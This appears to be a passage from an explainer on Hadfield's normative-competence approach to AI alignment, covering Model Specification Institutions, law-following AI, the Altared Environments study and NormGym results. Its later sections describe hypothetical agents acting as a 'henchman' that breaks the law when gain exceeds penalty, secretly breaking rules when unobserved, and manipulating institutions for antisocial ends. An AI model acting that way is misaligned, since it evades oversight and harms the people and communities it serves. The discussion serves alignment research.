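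Sarkar and colleagues' design might also reduce over-imitation. An agent that considers only rules an institution has announced has no reason to copy one member's habit of writing in lower case, because no chieftain has called for it. The orchard experiments did not test this, since the background agents had no irrelevant habits to copy.

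## How does the module fit Hadfield's approach to AI alignment?

Hadfield wants AI developers to build agents that can recognise the norms of whatever group they work in, instead of trying to give a model the right values in advance. The normative module was an early attempt at one part of this programme, which also calls for institutions that AI agents could consult. Most of these institutions don't exist yet.

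Hadfield set out the programme in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. She wrote it with Rakshit Trivedi, who also worked on the module, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on the 2018 silly-rules paper. The essay is mainly about how AI agents could take part in a democracy without undermining it.

### Why instructions always leave gaps

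The essay describes a hypothetical large retailer whose AI agent chooses suppliers by price, quality and reliability. A local official sends a message urging the retailer to drop a supplier. The agent's instructions don't cover this, and longer instructions would still leave gaps. Economists have long made the same point about contracts. The parties can't foresee every situation, and even if they could, they often couldn't say what would be best in each one.

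An incomplete objective can also do harm. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work showing that a system optimising such an objective may divert resources from whatever it leaves out. For example, if the retailer's agent scores suppliers only on price and delivery, a supplier can win the contract by spending less on safety.

People fill the gaps in their contracts with norms and laws, but these have gaps too. A rule has to be general to cover unforeseen cases, which leaves doubt about how it applies to particular ones. For example, an official might object that a supplier opposed his re-election, used unfair labour practices or insulted a wealthy resident. The right response may differ for each complaint and may depend on whether a court has confirmed the labour violation.

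Courts and elders exist to settle such doubts, but nobody can always predict how they will rule or whether people will act on the ruling. The rules also change, as they did when countries began to require seat belts. The essay concludes that an agent must work out which norms are in force when it acts, because its training can't contain them all.

### The case for the alternatives

Developers commonly use preference training, in which a model learns to give the kinds of answers that people preferred when comparing its outputs. Some also train the model to apply a written constitution, which is a list of principles. Hadfield rejected both as models of alignment in her 2025 talk. In her view, preference training wrongly treats norms as data stored in people's heads, and a constitution means little without institutions to decide what its general terms require.

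O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that leading chatbots are useful only because of these training methods, which developers also use to instil uncontroversial behaviour such as honesty. Publishing a constitution also lets outsiders read it and object.

O'Keefe and colleagues nevertheless think that developers lack the legitimacy to choose contested values for everyone. They propose agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They argue that in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. People broadly agree on where to find it, its rules are usually clearer than ethical maxims, and courts can settle disputes about it. They consider the case for such agents strongest in government, where agents that carried out any order could help officials abuse their power.

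Hadfield and her co-authors list law-following AI among the approaches that implicitly treat democratic values as something to encode once and for all. This criticism doesn't fit O'Keefe and colleagues' version, which explicitly rejects hard-coding a set of laws. They expect agents to find the relevant laws, keep up with changes and even consult lawyers in hard cases, so their agents would already be reading norms when they act.

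The two proposals differ more over norms that are not laws. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. O'Keefe and colleagues treat the resulting controversy as a reason to prefer law to developers' values. Hadfield treats the pictures as a failure of normative competence, because a human illustrator would have known what the client wanted or would have asked. Following the law would not have helped Gemini, since the law doesn't settle which picture a client needs. But O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that law should be the only constraint, so developers could combine the two approaches.

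### Institutions an agent could consult

The essay proposes that agents predict how institutions will classify an action and whether anyone will punish it, then adjust their behaviour. It also proposes that they help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with a firm that ignores court orders. This enforcement matters in Hadfield and Weingast's example of the two buyers, where the seller who could save 55 by cheating behaved honestly only because both buyers would boycott him. If an AI agent replaces the second buyer and never boycotts anyone, cheating becomes profitable again.

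Agents also need a source of information about norms. People pick up norms from the news, colleagues and lawyers, but an agent with a narrow task may see little of this. The essay therefore proposes Model Specification Institutions, which would write and interpret standards for AI agents. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would set the rules. AI companies have run their own public consultations, but here democratic procedures, rather than the developers, would determine who takes part, as they do for juries.

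Suppose a retailers' association sets up such an institution, and its specification document says that agents must not give in to political pressure when choosing suppliers. The retailer's agent could then consult it in several ways:

- **Reading the document.** If the official complains that a supplier opposed his re-election, the general rule is probably enough.
- **Learning from judged examples.** If he alleges unfair labour practices, the rule may be too vague. The institution could publish a set of decided cases, and developers could train agents on them.
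- **Asking during the task.** In a doubtful case, the agent could send a question through an online interface. A human jury would answer it, or a model would predict the jury's answer. The institution would regularly check these predictions against real jury decisions.

Retailers could choose whether to join. If a community doesn't want to leave a matter to individual choice, it could require agents to follow the law and could run its own institution to confirm, for example, that a court order exists.

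*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a related legal measure that would require developers to register their most advanced models with the government and disclose what they know about each model's abilities and risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for failing to check that a worker may legally work. This would spread enforcement among many buyers, as a boycott does, but with state backing. Governments could use the registry to see which models exist, but it would not give agents guidance on how to behave.

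An agent might also face several Model Specification Institutions at once. The retailer might subscribe to one and its supplier to another, while the city runs a third. None of them would gain authority by publishing a document, just as a chieftain in the orchard did not gain authority by calling for apples. The agent would still have to find out which institution the people around it follow, which is the problem the module addresses.

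### From weights to beliefs

The essay lists five capabilities that a normatively competent agent needs. One of them is "normative information seeking", which means identifying the institutions that supply norms and asking them when in doubt. The 2024 module tried only to identify those institutions. The chieftains in the orchard announced their rules at every step, so the agent never had to decide what to ask them. Its "normative queries" went to its own language model.

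In her 2025 talk, Hadfield described her group's work on the module as fairly simple at that stage. It used prompts to direct the model's attention to what others punished. She called it an open question whether agents need such special processing.

The 2026 proposal is more ambitious than the module, which keeps one weight for each institution on a fixed list. The proposed agent would hold beliefs about whole normative environments, each made up of a classification of actions, a pattern of responses to violations, and the way members behave as a result. It would give each possible environment a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. When planning, it would also consider what it could learn from each action. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

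Such an agent could handle the case of the lone chieftain, where the Weighted Majority Algorithm fails. It could compare the possibilities that everyone follows him, that everyone follows custom, and that he rules on harvests while elders rule on theft. It could also see the value of experimenting, because leaving out a habit once may bring criticism but can prevent many mistakes later.

The disadvantage is the number of possibilities. If a group classifies ten behaviours as punishable or not, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible classifications, even before the agent considers how members respond to violations. By comparison, three chieftains require only three weights. The agent can also draw wrong conclusions if its initial assumptions exclude the real environment, whereas Littlestone and Warmuth's limit on mistakes holds for any sequence of events.

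The authors hope that human norms share enough structure to make learning feasible. They call an agent competent to within a margin ε if, across a range of environments, it does at most ε worse than an agent that knew the norms from the start. They acknowledge that ε can't be very small where agents discover rules only by breaking them and being punished. An institution that answers agents' questions about the rules would remove this obstacle. However, the essay is a research agenda and does not test such an agent.

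### Does a visible rule help?

The altar study, *Altared Environments*, tested the institutional half of the programme in a simple form. Trivedi, Chandak, Blair, Sarkar, Weltman, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote the paper and presented it at the Agentic Markets workshop of ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference. Four of them also worked on the 2024 module.

Sixteen agents learned by trial and error in a berry game much like the one Vinitsky and colleagues used. In this game, a group does best by planting a single colour. Eating a berry earned an agent 1 point, or 2 if it was the agent's favourite colour. Planting earned nothing, so agents had an incentive to leave it to others.

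An agent could also "zap" another, which took 10 points from the target. The researchers compared three conditions, with red as the approved colour in the two that had a rule:

| Condition | Could agents see the rule? | Points for zapping a rule-breaker | Points for zapping a rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altar | Yes, by visiting the altar | +10 | −10 |
| Hidden rule | No | +10 | −10 |
| No rule | There was none | 0 | 0 |

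Without a rule, the agents failed to settle on a colour. With either kind of rule, more than 95% of the berries ended up the same colour. The agents with an altar reached this state sooner. They also earned more, even after the researchers excluded the points for zapping correctly. Some agents with a hidden rule still planted the wrong colour or nothing at all.

Only the comparison between the altar and the hidden rule isolates the effect of the institution, because the condition without a rule also removed the payments for punishing. In that comparison, the altar made coordination faster and more complete. Hadfield suggested in her 2025 talk that the problem is too hard without such institutions, especially when a group has many silly rules. Here the group had only one rule, about berries, and could coordinate on it without the altar.

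The environment rewarded agents for punishing correctly, so the experiment shows only that a visible rule helps agents who already have a reason to enforce it. The rule on the altar also never changed, although adapting to change is one of the main advantages Hadfield claims for institutions. *Altared Environments* leaves changing rules and conflicting altars to future work.

### How well can models read norms by themselves?

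NormGym tests the other half, competence. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of finishing tasks without a violation, at 55.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%, and four smaller open models between 0% and 3.3%. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, so the tasks themselves were not the main difficulty.

When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose from 44.0% to 90.7%. The model could mostly follow these norms, so its main weakness was learning them.

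People scored 88.0%, counting only the best performance on each norm. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a set of 25. The score shows that people can solve these problems, but not how well a typical person does, so it is less comparable than it looks.

The models' beliefs about the norm improved during roughly the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. It then saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but revised this belief only after it received a sanction for its own move.

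This failure gives some support to the module's design, in which a formula outside the language model keeps the record. Even a simple tally of unpunished moves would have been strong evidence against the model's belief. But NormGym did not test such a module.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others from the same families. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge the actions of others raised its score from 0.0% to 13.7%, but it still barely revised its beliefs after watching other agents. A larger model might gain more.

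The jump to 90.7% suggests that an institution able to state the norm could help agents a great deal. Defenders of written constitutions and law-following AI can cite the same result, because the model followed a stated rule far better than it could infer one. However, the researchers gave the model a complete and correct statement of the only norm that mattered. According to the incompleteness argument, agents will rarely have such a statement outside a test.

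### What if the group's norms are bad?

An agent that learns to avoid punishment will learn bad norms as readily as good ones, and it will have no reason to follow the good ones when nobody is watching.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the second danger with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because he may be punished for breaking it. Their AI equivalent is a "henchman", which breaks the law for its user whenever the likely gain exceeds the likely penalty. Normative competence alone could make an agent a better henchman, because an agent that predicts punishment well can also evade it.

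Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell recognise this problem and add a second requirement, normative compliance, which means keeping to the community's classifications even where a violation would probably go unpunished. They measure compliance by "sanction regret", the number of punishable actions an agent takes beyond those an established member would take in its place, with later actions counting for less. If an agent secretly breaks a rule 20 times where an established member would have broken it twice, its sanction regret is 18 before the discount for later actions, even though nobody has punished it.

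This defines the goal but not a way to train an agent to reach it. Sanction regret is also difficult to measure outside a simulation, because an evaluator would have to find hidden violations and know how the group would have classified them. The measure also gives every violation the same weight, so taking a bribe adds as much as using the wrong greeting.

The essay proposes democratic control as the answer to bad norms. The institutions that agents follow should respect the equal worth of all members, and members should be able to change them. The essay also says agents should distinguish between deliberate departures from a norm, meant to contest it, and unintended ones.

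Sanction regret does not make this distinction. The essay mentions laws requiring businesses to serve customers of all races to show how a democracy can change its rules. But in a town that punished businesses for serving everyone, an agent with no sanction regret would have turned some customers away because of their race, and an agent that contested the norm would have scored worse. The essay refers to "(fair) punishment", but its definitions of competence and compliance do not require the punishment to be fair. Democratic control reduces this danger but does not remove it, because majorities can choose unjust rules and many communities are not democratic. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that law-following AI has a similar problem, because the law can require immoral acts.

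Sarkar and colleagues also warned in 2024 that agents that learn about institutions might choose particular ones, or manipulate the system for antisocial purposes. This risk could grow if Hadfield's programme succeeds. An institution has authority because others enforce its rulings, and the 2026 essay predicts that AI agents will do much of this enforcing. If agents handled most of the trade in a market, whoever controlled them could decide which institution the market obeyed. Choosing an institution's members democratically would then offer little protection, because the agents could enforce another institution's rulings instead.
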